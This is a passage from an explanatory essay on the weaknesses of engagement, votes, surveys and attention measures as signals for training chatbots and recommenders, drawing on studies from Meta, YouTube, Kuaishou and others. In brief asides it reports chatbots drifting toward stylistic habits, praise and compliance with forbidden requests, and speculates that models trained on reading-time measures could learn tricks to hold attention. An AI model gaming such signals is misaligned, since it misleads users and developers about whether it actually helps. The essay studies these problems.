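Skimming could still have added to the problem. When a long answer opens by praising the question, someone who reads only the first line sees the praise but can't tell whether the answer is correct. A developer could test this by placing the same compliment at the beginning of some replies and at the end of others. If the compliment raised approval only at the beginning, people were probably not reading to the end. If it raised approval equally in both places, skimming would be a less likely explanation. The published accounts describe no such test.

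Engagement can also rise because users like a style. Meta's chatbot gained 1.7 per cent in breadth when it could generate images on request, and a later version that added images unprompted gained a further 2.1 per cent, partly because of other improvements. Pictures appeal to people who don't want to read, but attentive users may enjoy them just as much.

A chatbot's style may change during training for reasons other than users' approval. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that their reward model scored, so using them could not increase the chatbot's reward. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot had learned to use more of them from earlier messages in the training conversations.

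Even when people have clearly made a choice, their memory of it is weak evidence of how carefully they made it. The annotators who failed to notice swapped replies are an example. Telling inattention apart from taste requires some control over what people see, or evidence of what they read.

### What an A/B test on engagement establishes

An A/B test assigns users at random, so it can show that a new model caused a change in behaviour. If people sent 19 per cent more messages with Meta's version 13 and the statistical error was about 2 points, chance is very unlikely to explain the increase. The test doesn't show why they sent more. They may have enjoyed the conversation, found it hard to stop or needed more attempts to get what they wanted.

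Meta's measure of depth also leaves out anyone who was inactive all week, so it can rise when light users leave. Suppose 50 light users send two messages each and 50 heavy users send 20 each, for an average of 11. If a new model causes 20 light users to leave and nothing else changes, the average rises to 13.25. That is a 20 per cent increase in depth, even though users send fewer messages in total. Breadth would fall because it includes the people who left. In Meta's tests, the largest increases in depth came with significant increases in breadth, so losing light users is unlikely to explain them.

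A one-week test can also be too short. A new feature may attract people for a few days because it is new, and the test can't detect regret that users feel on day 30. Early gains can fade, as they did with the newspaper's automatic renewal.

Nie and colleagues aimed to raise engagement and used engagement as the final test. Their study provides good evidence that a company can raise engagement over successive versions, but it can't show whether users benefited. Some of the changes probably helped people. Between versions 9 and 15, the share of users' prompts that the chatbot needlessly refused fell from 48.8 to 20.4 per cent. An earlier series of versions also became much better at staying in the character a user had specified. These results come from separate tests, and a version could have improved on them while engagement fell, or the reverse.

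OpenAI had some evidence that more use is not always better. Its researchers worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to survey more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and follow 981 people for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that those who used the chatbot most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm, because lonely or distressed people may turn to a chatbot more often. But developers can't assume that the most engaged users benefit most.

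A/B tests can also bring engagement back into training after developers have excluded it from the reward. Nie and colleagues chose one reinforcement learning method over another partly because it produced 1.52 per cent more breadth. They also found that training on recent conversations gave 10.6 per cent more depth than training on older ones. The reward in these comparisons did not include thumbs-ups, but engagement still determined which method looked better, and errors in that measure could accumulate over many such decisions.

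After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI committed to blocking a release based on testers' judgement even when A/B tests look good. This gives weight to a few people who have read the answers closely, but it relies on their taste.

### Votes in public arenas

Public arenas rank AI models by users' votes. In Chatbot Arena, a visitor asks a question, gets answers from two anonymous models and chooses between them. Hiding the names removes the influence of a famous brand, but a vote alone does not show whether the visitor read both answers.

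The effect of hurried voting depends on how hurried voters choose. Suppose 60 per cent of voters read carefully and prefer model A to model B 70 per cent of the time, while the other 40 per cent hurry and choose at random. Model A then wins 62 per cent of votes (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5), so it still ranks first but with a smaller lead than it has among careful readers.

If hurried voters pick the answer that looks longer and more polished, and that answer is always model B's, model A wins only 42 per cent of votes. In this example, B overtakes A once more than about 29 per cent of voters are hurried. Careful readers may also prefer headings and bullet points, so an advantage for well-formatted answers doesn't measure how many votes were hurried.

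In an experiment at Meta, the noise in single judgements largely hid a real improvement in reward models. Three annotators independently compared the same pairs of replies, and Nie and colleagues tested the models against either one randomly chosen annotator's verdict or only the pairs on which all three agreed. Against single verdicts, accuracy barely changed with training, going from 59.0 per cent to between 58.9 and 60.2. On the unanimous pairs, it rose from 66.8 per cent to about 71.

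The annotators may have disagreed because they were careless, had different tastes or saw replies that were about equally good. Unanimous pairs are also easier to judge. The experiment therefore doesn't estimate inattention, and trained annotators differ from website visitors. But it suggests that an arena should sometimes show the same pair of answers to several people, to measure how much of the ranking depends on comparisons that people can't agree on. This wouldn't detect hurried voters who all prefer the longer answer, since they would agree with one another.

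Visitors to Chatbot Arena also want different things than everyday users do. Liu and colleagues found that Arena conversations were shorter than those in WildChat and contained more odd or ill-defined tasks, as one would expect from people testing a model. Some of the praise went to models that had complied with a forbidden request. Even if every visitor read both answers to the end, their votes could favour a model that is entertaining to test over one that is more useful for everyday work.

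## Estimating whether anyone was paying attention

Votes, thumbs-ups and finished episodes would be easier to interpret if the log also showed whether the person had been paying attention. Researchers have tried to infer this from button presses, prompts, test questions, mouse movements and cameras, though the more informative methods tend to be more intrusive.

### Time since the last button press

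The simplest method is to assume that someone who has just pressed a button is paying attention, and that this becomes less likely as time passes. Permadi (2018) tested it in *Improving Recommender Systems Algorithms for Personalized Music Video Television*, using data from XITE, an Amsterdam company whose television service plays music videos one after another. Viewers choose a channel but not the individual videos. They can press "like" or skip, and if they do nothing, the next video starts.

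Permadi's rule counts a completed video only if it is among the first N completed after the viewer's last button press. Suppose somebody has played a video to the end five times and skipped it three times after watching 5 per cent. The average fraction played is (5 × 1 + 3 × 0.05)/8, or 0.64, and anything above 0.5 counts as a sign that they like the video. But if N is 1 and only one of the five full plays came straight after a button press, the rule ignores the other four. The average falls to (1 + 3 × 0.05)/4, or 0.29, and the video counts as one they don't like.

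Nobody had recorded who was watching, so Permadi couldn't check the rule's estimates of attention. Instead, he tested whether the rule helped a recommender predict which videos people would later like. When completed plays were the only positive evidence in training, the rule improved predictions in all four periods he studied. When training also included people's earlier likes, the rule improved predictions very little, and not at all for videos people hadn't seen before. This makes sense because someone has to be present to press the like button.

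The improvement doesn't prove that the rule removed unattended plays. People can press "like" only when they have the remote to hand, so videos that play soon after a button press may predict likes partly because both come from the viewer's more active sessions.

Any cut-off also discards some genuine viewing. Suppose that with each video after a button press, a fifth of the people still paying attention stop doing so. In a run of ten videos, a viewer then pays attention to 3.6 on average. If the recommender keeps only the first three, about two of them had the viewer's attention, which is a much higher proportion, but it discards the other 1.6 that did.

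The cut-off probably discards the most viewing data from satisfied viewers. In a workshop paper appended to the thesis, Permadi and two co-authors explain that XITE wanted people to enjoy long runs of good videos without pressing skip. The better a recommender does this, the fewer buttons people press and the more of their viewing the cut-off discards. XITE also judged improvements by session duration, which unattended playback inflates.

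### People who keep watching something they don't want

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, searched logs for a different kind of misleading play. They define "tolerance" as unwanted engagement that people continue after realizing they aren't interested. Logs can't show that realization, so on video platforms they count a play as tolerance if the user clicked on the video but watched a smaller share of it than is usual for that user.

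The second of two surveys of members of a Chinese community for software developers received 2,879 valid responses. Fifty-nine per cent of respondents said they felt frustrated or felt they had wasted their time when they explored a recommendation at length and then lost interest. Seventy per cent said they would eventually leave a platform where this kept happening.

People don't always do what they say they would in surveys, so Zou and colleagues also ran A/B tests on a Chinese video platform with tens of millions of active users. Its recommender had treated every click as positive. They relabelled tolerance as negative for two test groups. For two others, they made it a weak positive, with a weight that shrank the further the play fell below the user's average. Each group had 80,000 users, and each test lasted seven days.

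| Group | How training treated tolerance | Change in users returning the next day | Change in time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negative | +0.67% | −1.18% |
| 2 | Negative | +0.36% | −1.28% |
| 3 | Weak positive | +0.15% | +0.03% |
| 4 | Weak positive | +0.58% | −1.77% |

Daily changes in retention ranged from −1.82 to +2.70 per cent, so no group's result is very convincing by itself. But retention rose on 21 of the 28 days across the four groups, which makes a small real improvement plausible. A company that judged the change by time spent would probably have rejected it.

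The method looks for short plays, so it misses a viewer who sleeps through a whole video, and it can make that error worse. Suppose someone watches 40 per cent of a typical video when awake, but one play in five runs to the end while they sleep. Their recorded average rises to 52 per cent. If they then watch 45 per cent of a video while awake, that is more than usual for them but below their recorded average, so the recommender will label the play as tolerance, while counting the plays they slept through as clear positives.

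The rule also counts some plays as merely tolerated for anyone whose viewing varies, even if they enjoyed everything, because some of their plays must fall below their own average. It needs a correction for video length as well.

### Asking whether anyone is there

Asking viewers whether they are still watching can provide information that the log lacks. Netflix says its "Are you still watching?" message keeps people from losing their place or using internet data when they aren't watching. On phones and computers, it appears after three episodes in a row if the viewer hasn't touched the player controls, so someone watching 20-minute episodes would see it after an hour.

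Other services use prompts to make audience figures more accurate. OzTAM, Australia's official television audience measurement provider, requires services to confirm that somebody is still watching after a long period without interaction, according to *When Will The Message Appear?*, a help page from the broadcaster SBS. SBS waits about four hours before asking, much like YouTube's autoplay on Wi-Fi.

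In the United States, the Media Rating Council's *CTV/Advanced TV Reference Document* (2021) requires inactivity rules that end unnaturally long sessions, and it requires disclosure of how continuous play affects advertisements. It also warns that a streaming device with its own power supply can keep playing after someone has switched off the television. The log then shows an active session even though the screen is dark and nobody could see a prompt.

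An answer to a prompt shows that somebody was near the remote, but not that they had followed the last three episodes. If nobody answers, the viewer may have fallen asleep, left the room, or decided to go to bed when the prompt appeared. A recommender could still give less weight to everything that played since the last button press when nobody answers.

Platforms could learn more by showing prompts at random times in a small random sample of sessions. If people fail to answer 30 per cent of prompts during a programme at 1 a.m. but only 10 per cent during the same programme at 8 p.m., the difference is a rough estimate of how much more often it plays unattended at the later hour. This method would miss people who are awake but ignoring the screen. If prompts became frequent, people would probably start dismissing them by habit, as they do with a coding agent's permission requests.

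Users can also indicate that they may not be paying attention. Setting a sleep timer, which stops playback after a period the user chooses, suggests that they may soon be asleep. Spotify lets listeners exclude a playlist from the "taste profile" behind their recommendations, so rain sounds played overnight needn't affect later suggestions.

These controls rely on the user, who knows most about what happened. But someone who didn't expect to fall asleep won't have set a timer, and few people are likely to remove the episodes they slept through from their history the next morning.

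### Questions with known answers

Companies that pay people to compare AI replies can test whether the raters are reading them, for example by mixing in golden questions, to which the company already knows the answers. Anthropic did much the same when it showed testers a dangerous command among ordinary permission requests.

Questions with a right answer are hard to find in preference data, because careful people often disagree about which of two replies is better. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, use a reward model to pick the pairs where its confidence is highest. In most of the six datasets they tested, one reward model's choices matched human choices more than 90 per cent of the time on the tenth of pairs where it was most confident.

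They then tested golden questions on 90 annotators and compared them with explicit instructions such as "Please select the first option". For each kind of test, they compared accuracy on the ordinary questions between annotators who answered every test question correctly and those who made at least one mistake. The gap was larger with golden questions, probably because an instruction is easy to spot, so somebody who skims can obey it and go back to skimming, while a golden question looks like all the others.

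But a company shouldn't demand a perfect score. If careful annotators get 95 per cent of golden questions right, only 60 per cent will get ten out of ten. An annotator who guesses on 30 per cent of the items would have a 13 per cent chance of the same score. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend between a few tens and a hundred golden questions, and warn that annotators can attack a system that has too few.

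Letting a reward model choose the questions is also risky. If the model tends to favour long replies, as Wu's models did when trained on partly reversed labels, the longer reply will be the "right" answer to many golden questions, and an annotator who always picks the longer one will look careful. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest having human experts check the model's selection, which could reduce the risk.

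### Asking the same question twice

An expert can also label some of the same pairs and compare answers. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) shows that this can take a lot of work when many pairs are close. On three of the paper's four datasets, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 answers to tell a careful annotator from a somewhat careless one with reasonable reliability. If an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week, the expert would have to relabel between a tenth and half of them.

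They propose showing annotators some pairs twice. In their model, an annotator labels a share η of items carefully and flips a coin for the rest. The chance that the two answers to a repeated item agree is

P(same answer) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ allows for careful people sometimes changing their minds. If δ is 0.1, a fully careful annotator agrees with their earlier answer 95 per cent of the time, one who is careful on 80 per cent of items does so 86 per cent of the time, and one who always guesses does so half the time. The company doesn't need to know which answer is right, so annotators with unusual tastes aren't penalized for them.

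The formula treats inattentive choices as coin flips, which is a poor model of habitual clicking. If somebody always picks the longer reply, the formula will estimate η at 1.11, which is above the highest possible level of care. The table shows the results that some simple habits would produce in different tests.

| Annotator | Golden questions | Same pair shown twice | Shown twice, with the replies swapped |
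|---|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully | About 95% right | About 95% agreement | About 95% agreement |
| Guesses | 50% right | 50% agreement | 50% agreement |
| Always picks the reply on the left | About 50% right | 100% agreement | No agreement |
| Always picks the longer reply | Depends on how often the longer reply is right | 100% agreement | 100% agreement |

A company could catch annotators who always pick the longer reply by including golden questions on which the shorter reply is clearly better.

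### Working to the pass mark

Testing also changes how people work, especially if their pay depends on the results. Suppose annotators earn a bonus for getting at least 80 of 100 golden questions right. An annotator who usually gets 90 per cent right is almost certain to pass, and one who relaxes until they get 85 per cent right still has about a 93 per cent chance. With 400 questions and the same 80 per cent pass mark, they could drop to 82.5 per cent and have nearly the same chance. A longer test measures their effort more precisely, but it lets them work closer to the pass mark without much risk of failing.

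Liu, Cai and colleagues show mathematically that if annotators' effort were fixed above the pass mark, the uncertainty about whether they pass would shrink exponentially as the company added questions. When annotators adjust their effort, the uncertainty shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of questions.

In theory, paying a little more for each correct or consistent answer works better than a single bonus. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare the company's outcome with an ideal in which it could observe effort directly. Quadrupling the number of test items reduces the shortfall by a little more than half with a single bonus, and by three quarters with pay that rises steadily with the score. These results assume that annotators know the rules and weigh money against effort, and that the score reflects effort. But an annotator who has found a rule that passes the test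 could collect the extra pay without reading more carefully.

Testing ordinary users in the same way would be hard, because deliberately putting wrong answers in a chatbot's replies would mislead anyone who didn't notice them.

### Mouse movements and gaze

Sensors can track people as they read, without asking them anything. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) paid online workers to ask chatbots about topics of their choice. In the main experiment, workers saw two replies side by side and chose the better one. About ten times a second, the website recorded the mouse position and used the webcam to estimate where the worker was looking.

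The researchers then tried to predict workers' choices in 695 comparisons. A reward model given only the text was right about 55 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing. Adding mouse and gaze data raised this to 64 per cent. Workers tended to spend more time on the reply they preferred and to read further into it.

The 64 per cent accuracy is probably a slight overestimate, because Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the comparisons they later used for testing. With every feature included, accuracy was 60.7 per cent.

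They also used the predictions to train eight small language models. Another AI model scored the small models' replies from 1 to 10 before and after training.

| Information used to predict choices | Choices predicted correctly | Gain in score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the replies | 55.5% | 0.12 |
| Gaze and text length | 60.9% | 0.11 |
| Mouse and text length | 62.7% | 0.35 |
| Mouse, gaze and text length | 64.2% | 0.19 |

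Mouse data was more useful than webcam data. Adding gaze data improved the predictions but made the training results worse, and Chang and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from noise in it. The mouse was most informative for long replies, because people had to move it to the text box to scroll. For short replies, it often stayed still while they read, and the model relied more on gaze. A still mouse could therefore mean that someone was reading a short reply carefully or had left the computer.

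The participants were also unusually attentive. Chang and colleagues recruited 83 workers and removed 24 after checking how much of the text each had looked at and how well they could summarize the conversation. The remaining 59 had to ask at least three questions, spend at least 90 seconds on each topic and give a rating before they could continue. Even so, the recordings suggested that some "barely read the response at all".

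The screening makes sense for a study of preferences, but it removed many of the people an attention detector would need to recognize. The results therefore show that mouse movements can help predict which reply an attentive reader prefers. These results may not apply to ordinary users, who can leave after one line.

The method also works only on replies that someone has already seen, because it needs a recording of how that person read them. A developer could use it to label past conversations, but not to score thousands of new replies during reinforcement learning unless people read those too.

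### Privacy

Chang and colleagues had their workers' consent, stored no video and anonymized the data before release. They warn that their results might encourage companies to track people's mouse or eye movements without consent. Mouse tracking is the bigger concern in some ways, because a browser asks for permission before a website can use the webcam but not before the website records mouse movements.

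Cameras on televisions can also film children and visitors who never agreed to be filmed. Permadi and his co-authors considered a sensor that would show whether anyone was watching XITE's channels, but described it as intrusive. Even a system that stored only the labels "attentive" and "inattentive" would build up a record of when people fall asleep.

Many people have objected to having cameras on their televisions. TV Tech's *Consumers turn cold shoulder to TVs watching them, study finds* describes a survey of 6,180 Americans and Europeans, conducted in the era of Microsoft's Kinect camera. Forty-three per cent said they would never allow a camera or similar sensor on their television, or would probably never see the benefit. Another 20 per cent had reservations but wouldn't object if it led to a much better service, and 14 per cent didn't care.

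The survey is too old to show what people would accept today. But the strongest objections came from women, older people and people with lower incomes. If that is still true, a recommender that used attention data only from volunteers would have the least information about these groups.

### When attention becomes the target

A measure of attention can become a target, just as watch time can. If a recommender counts only videos that finish soon after a button press, the service has a reason to add more buttons. On SBS, pausing or opening the player menu may reset the inactivity timer, and accepting an offer of the next episode may also prevent the inactivity prompt. A service that wanted longer recorded sessions could therefore add more menus and offers, and viewers would seem more attentive without caring any more about the programme.

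A chatbot trained on how long and how far people read could learn to put the answer in the last paragraph, or to write sentences that people have to read twice. After Chang and colleagues trained models on predictions from mouse movements, the models' replies got shorter, by about 11 per cent on average. But they did only one round of training on a fixed set of replies, which gave the models little opportunity to learn such tricks.

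Even a perfect measure of attention would show only that someone considered a reply, not that it helped them. A person who reads a wrong answer to a medical question to the end and believes it may be worse off than someone who skimmed it. Someone checking the time of the next train may need only two seconds to find it, but a system that rewarded attention would rank that answer below a long explanation of train delays.

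## Signals that come closer to what people value

Someone who plays rain sounds to fall asleep listens longest on the nights when the sounds don't work. They stop listening after ten minutes on a good night, but lie awake and hear three hours of the recording on a bad one. The log shows eight hours of playback for both nights, and even a perfect measure of attention would rank the bad night higher.

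People can get value from something without paying attention to it, and compulsive scrollers pay attention without getting value. Whether unattended playback is valuable depends on the person's purpose. Someone who plays rain sounds to fall asleep and someone who dozes off during a crime series both leave hours of unattended playback, but the first person wanted to sleep and the second wanted to follow the story.

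One recording can also serve different purposes. A student may play a history lecture on Monday to revise for an exam and on Tuesday to fall asleep. If the student dozes off both times, the lecture has failed on Monday and worked on Tuesday, so no single score for the lecture can describe both sessions.

Purposes are private, but people often reveal them. Somebody who searches for "rain sounds for sleep" at 11 p.m. has made their purpose fairly clear. Conflicting purposes are harder to handle. A viewer may want to finish a film and also to be in bed by midnight, and they may judge their decision to finish it more harshly the next morning, when they are tired, than they did as the credits rolled. Neither judgement is necessarily the right one. The rain listener may not know whether the sounds helped, since they might have fallen asleep just as quickly in silence.

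The table compares five kinds of evidence that a platform could use alongside watch time.

| Signal | What it measures | What it costs | Who is missing | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later satisfaction survey | The person's own judgement | Interruptions, for few answers | People who ignore surveys, including many who weren't watching | Careless answers, loyal fans, organised critics, convenient wording |
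| Deliberate acts, such as searching, saving or recommending | What someone took trouble over | Little to collect, but the acts are rare | People who enjoy things quietly | Angry replies, habitual sharing, things saved and never opened |
| Stated preferences and controls | What someone says they want to see | The user's time | People who never open a settings menu | Aspirations, defaults, false reports about rivals |
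| Outcomes, such as a finished task or a remembered fact | Whether the person achieved a purpose | Long waits, and data from outside the platform | People whose purpose is unknown or who can't be followed up | Easy tasks, teaching to the test |
| Choices with a price | What someone would need to be paid to go without | Real money | People who won't take part at any affordable price | Income, habit, fear of missing out |

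### Asking people afterwards

YouTube has spent years looking for a better measure than minutes watched. Bergen and Shaw (2019), in *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'*, reported that the company had introduced two new internal measures. One covered all the time people spent on the site, including time reading and writing comments. The other, "quality watch time", was meant to identify videos that did more than keep people on their phones, but the company had not yet decided how to calculate it.

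In 2021 YouTube described a measure called "valued watchtime". Some viewers rate a video from one to five stars, and the time they spent on it counts only if they give it four or five. A model trained on these ratings predicts how other viewers would have rated the video. This should remove many of the hours that people regret, but it still measures value in minutes. Taken literally, the measure counts 480 minutes for a five-star night of rain sounds and two minutes for a five-star video about fixing a leaking tap.

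YouTube says in its current help pages that one of its recommendation system's two goals is to maximize "long-term viewer satisfaction", and it lists satisfaction surveys among eight primary signals. Todd Beaupré of YouTube has said that the company tries to understand how viewers feel as well as what they do, according to Search Engine Journal. YouTube doesn't say in the help pages how much the surveys count, and it says homepage recommendations rely mainly on watch history.

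One reason may be that so few people answer. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-tap question used at Kuaishou, "Are you satisfied with this video?" It appeared on about 0.5 per cent of video views, and fewer than 2 per cent of those produced a response, so a million views yielded fewer than 100 answers.

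Li, He and colleagues trained a small, separate part of the model on the survey answers, because clicks and plays would swamp them if all the data were mixed together. They then used this part as a reference while adjusting the main ranking towards videos that people had called satisfying. In a seven-day A/B test in two parts of the platform, satisfied answers rose by 0.9 and 0.5 per cent, and dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7 and 1.1 per cent. Watch time rose by about half a per cent.

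These gains are small, but they appear in what people said as well as in what they did. However, the question appears during playback, once someone has watched for seven seconds or half the video, so it can't capture regret the next morning. Li, He and colleagues checked that the answers were valid by showing that people who said they were satisfied also engaged more than usual with the video. This is only partly reassuring, because answers that always agreed with behaviour would not be worth collecting.

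The word "satisfaction" can also be used for measures of engagement. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) tested an addition to the same ranking system and reported gains on "user satisfaction metrics". The metrics were retention, time in the app, watch time, views, likes, follows, forwards and comments, several of which could rise while a viewer was asleep.

### How good are predicted answers?

Survey answers are so rare that platforms mostly rank by predictions of them. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a day-long workshop of 18 experts, with staff from seven major platforms. Five of the seven already used surveys about individual items. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, which studies technology policy, found that using surveys in recommendations was "far from pervasive", so the practice may be concentrated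 among the largest companies.

One platform at the workshop said its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers. Suppose it shows a user the 10% of items with the highest predicted ratings. If ratings and predictions are normally distributed, the user would rate those items about 0.35 standard deviations above average. With perfect predictions, the figure would be 1.75. The platform's predictions may still matter a lot over billions of recommendations, but they are a weak guide to what one person will think of a particular video.

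The wording of a survey question also affects the answers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, people often answer "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" differently. Nearly everyone picks four or five on a five-point scale, which may be why one YouTube survey offered mostly superlatives, up to "absolutely outstanding". A company can also try out wordings until it finds one that supports a change it already wants to make.

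Users can distort surveys as well. Bergen and Shaw reported that loyal viewers tend to give glowing answers about their favourite stars, while organised groups sometimes submit negative ones as sabotage. Platforms can limit this by surveying users at random, because fans can't choose to take the survey the way they can choose to like every video.

### A question chosen because it predicts return

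Meta has published one of the fullest accounts of turning survey answers into a ranking signal. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked users of a large social media platform how likely they were to return "to view more posts like this". Between December 2024 and January 2025, they collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. Other users answered one of two older questions: whether the video was worth their time (76,263 answers) or whether it matched their interests (58,872). The surveys appeared at random, including after videos that people had skipped.

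The researchers then tested whether each answer helped predict if the person would come back the next day. A model using only behaviour, content and demographics was right 78 per cent of the time. Adding the new question raised its accuracy to 83 per cent, while adding "Was this video worth your time?" left it at 78.

Bakhshi and colleagues regard this as a strength of their question, and it is one for predicting return. But the result also casts doubt on next-day return as a measure of value, because people's answers about whether a video had been worth their time did not further improve the model's predictions of whether they would return. A compulsive scroller could honestly answer that they were very likely to return and that the video had been a waste of time.

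To use the answers in ranking, the team trained a simple logistic regression model to predict whether a user would say "likely" or "very likely" rather than "unlikely" or "very unlikely", leaving out neutral answers. The model's inputs included predicted engagement, past interactions, facts about the video and signs of dislike. Videos with a predicted chance of a positive answer above 76 per cent got a fixed boost. Those below 38 per cent moved down, and the lower the prediction, the further they moved. Videos in between kept their place. The team set the lower threshold so that about 60 per cent of demotions would be correct.

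| Measure | Change in the 14-day A/B test |
|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.03% (± 0.026) |
| Like rate | +0.17% (± 0.10) |
| Skip rate | −0.19% (± 0.085) |
| Reported content | −1.4% (± 0.11) |
| "Not interested" clicks | −2.6% (± 1.3) |

The increase in sessions is three extra visits for every 10,000. The falls in complaints are much larger and probably better evidence that people had a better experience, since someone has to notice a video to report it. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that two weeks is too short to establish lasting benefits to users.

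They don't report the survey's response rate. To correct for non-response, they gave more weight to answers from under-represented groups, defined by traits such as age, region and activity level. This can't correct for differences in attention within a group. Suppose that 60 per cent of the people in one group were watching and 10 per cent of these answered, compared with 1 per cent of the others. About 94 per cent of the answers would then come from people who were watching, and giving the whole group more weight wouldn't change that. The model therefore learns mostly from the answers of attentive people, but it is applied to everyone.

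### Acts that take some trouble

A person must be awake to search for a video, save it or send it to a friend. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues described thought such actions better predicted long-term retention than passive ones. Their examples were bookmarking a post, following its author and writing a long comment instead of a short one. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds Webinar Deck March2025* (2025) similarly advises platforms to consider signals that are "deliberative, clear, or onerous".

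But people can also put in effort because they are angry. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X about their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others. They used a language model to label the values expressed in posts from accounts these users followed. The posts matched users' values fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The values that X's algorithm amplified had a correlation of −0.15 with users' own values, so the algorithm tended to favour posts expressing values that users cared about less.

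The researchers suspected that replies were a poor signal of what people value. Posts that people liked or reposted generally fitted their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. The correlations for replies were 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats. Replying takes more effort than liking, but people often reply to argue. According to documentation from 2023, X could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

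The evidence about replies is thin. Participants produced only 961 likes, reposts and replies in the day after the researchers collected their feeds, and about 65 of these (6.8 per cent) were replies. Epstein and colleagues say that the proposed loop, in which people argue with posts and so receive more like them, still needs a causal test. Even so, a platform shouldn't assume that a deliberate act expresses approval.

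Habit affects these acts too. YouTube says its system learns to give little weight to shares from someone who shares everything they watch, including videos they rate at one or two stars. The same reasoning would help with approvals, because a thumbs-up from someone who approves one answer in a hundred is more informative than one from someone who approves every answer.

Deliberate acts are most useful when someone plays rain sounds to fall asleep. The listener searches for the sounds and sets a sleep timer while still awake, and together these acts show that the next eight hours of audio are for sleep. A recommender could then offer more rain sounds at bedtime without concluding that the listener would enjoy them during the day.

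### What people say they want to see

Platforms can also ask people what they want in their feeds. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023 and collected two sets of tweets for each. One set was the first ten tweets in the user's ordinary timeline, which Twitter ranked by predicted engagement. The other was the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

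Users preferred the engagement-ranked tweets by only 0.06 standard deviations, and for political tweets they preferred the chronological set by 0.18. The political tweets the algorithm chose were also much angrier. But an analyst with only usage data would think that users strongly preferred the engagement ranking. Cunningham and colleagues cite a long-running Twitter test in which people with a chronological feed saw about 38 per cent fewer tweets a day.

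Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the ten tweets each person said they most wanted. Its tweets were happier, less angry and less partisan. But nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. This made the feed more one-sided, and attacks on the other side stayed about as common. When the researchers broke ties by putting less hostile tweets first, hostility to the other side fell a lot and the feed didn't become more one-sided.

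The researchers assembled this third timeline afterwards from about 20 tweets per person, so nobody used it. A platform could choose from thousands of tweets, including civil posts by opponents. Participants also had to answer questions about every tweet, which is tiring, and some may have rushed even though the researchers removed those who failed attention checks.

Stated preferences may also describe who someone would like to be. A viewer might ask for documentaries every January but watch comedies for the rest of the year. This doesn't prove that the viewer prefers comedies, which may just be easier to start, but filling the homepage with documentaries would also be a mistake because the viewer would resent them. A platform could offer both for a few weeks and later ask the viewer which evenings felt well spent.

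Permanent controls, such as "see less like this", let people state preferences without waiting for a survey. Most platforms at the workshop said that, apart from following accounts, only a few per cent of users used these controls. Use also depends heavily on the default setting. Cunningham and colleagues quote an internal Meta document about an option to hide the number of likes on posts. When people had to turn it on, 0.72 per cent did, but when it was already on, 35 per cent left it on. A setting left at its default is therefore weak evidence of what a user prefers.

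These controls can be valuable when people use them. Facebook trained a model to predict who would dismiss a post by clicking the small cross in its corner. Using the predictions in ranking raised "worth your time" survey scores by 3.3 per cent. People can also abuse the controls, for example by reporting posts they merely disagree with, so some platforms limit how much one user's reports count.

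Other researchers have tried letting people choose the values behind a feed. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), 141 people compared two versions of their own Twitter feed and picked the one with more content reflecting a value they held. This checks that such a feed shows more of the chosen value. A longer experiment is needed to find out whether people are better off with it.

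### Changing the feed and measuring the benefit

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran one of the largest experiments of this sort, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. For up to six months around the 2024 US election, 9,386 people used a browser extension that showed them Facebook, Reddit and X with either the normal ranking or one of five alternatives. Some of the alternatives moved constructive posts up, one also moved hostile posts down, and another inserted news from credible sources.

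On average, the new rankings reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own side and the other shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. A ten-day experiment on X, published in 2025, had produced a similar shift of 2.1 points by ranking hostile partisan posts lower. But participants in the larger study reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (−0.038 standard deviations), and their well-being and news knowledge did not detectably change.

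People's reported experience fell most under the ranking that added news and one that showed posts contradicting political stereotypes. The added news reduced hostility but didn't measurably improve news knowledge. People could reasonably disagree about whether a less hostile electorate is worth a slightly less pleasant feed, and surveys of individual satisfaction can't settle that.

Time spent would have been a poor guide to any of this. It fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. Stray and colleagues measured it more carefully than most platforms do. They combined whether the page was active with whether new posts were appearing, so a tab left open should have added little. The extension worked only on computers, and most people use social media on their phones, so changing a whole platform could have larger effects.

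Cunningham and colleagues report that even large ranking changes usually move measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.05, an experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group. For an effect of 0.02, it needs about 39,000. A smaller study that finds no effect may simply have had too few people to detect one.

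### Did it work?

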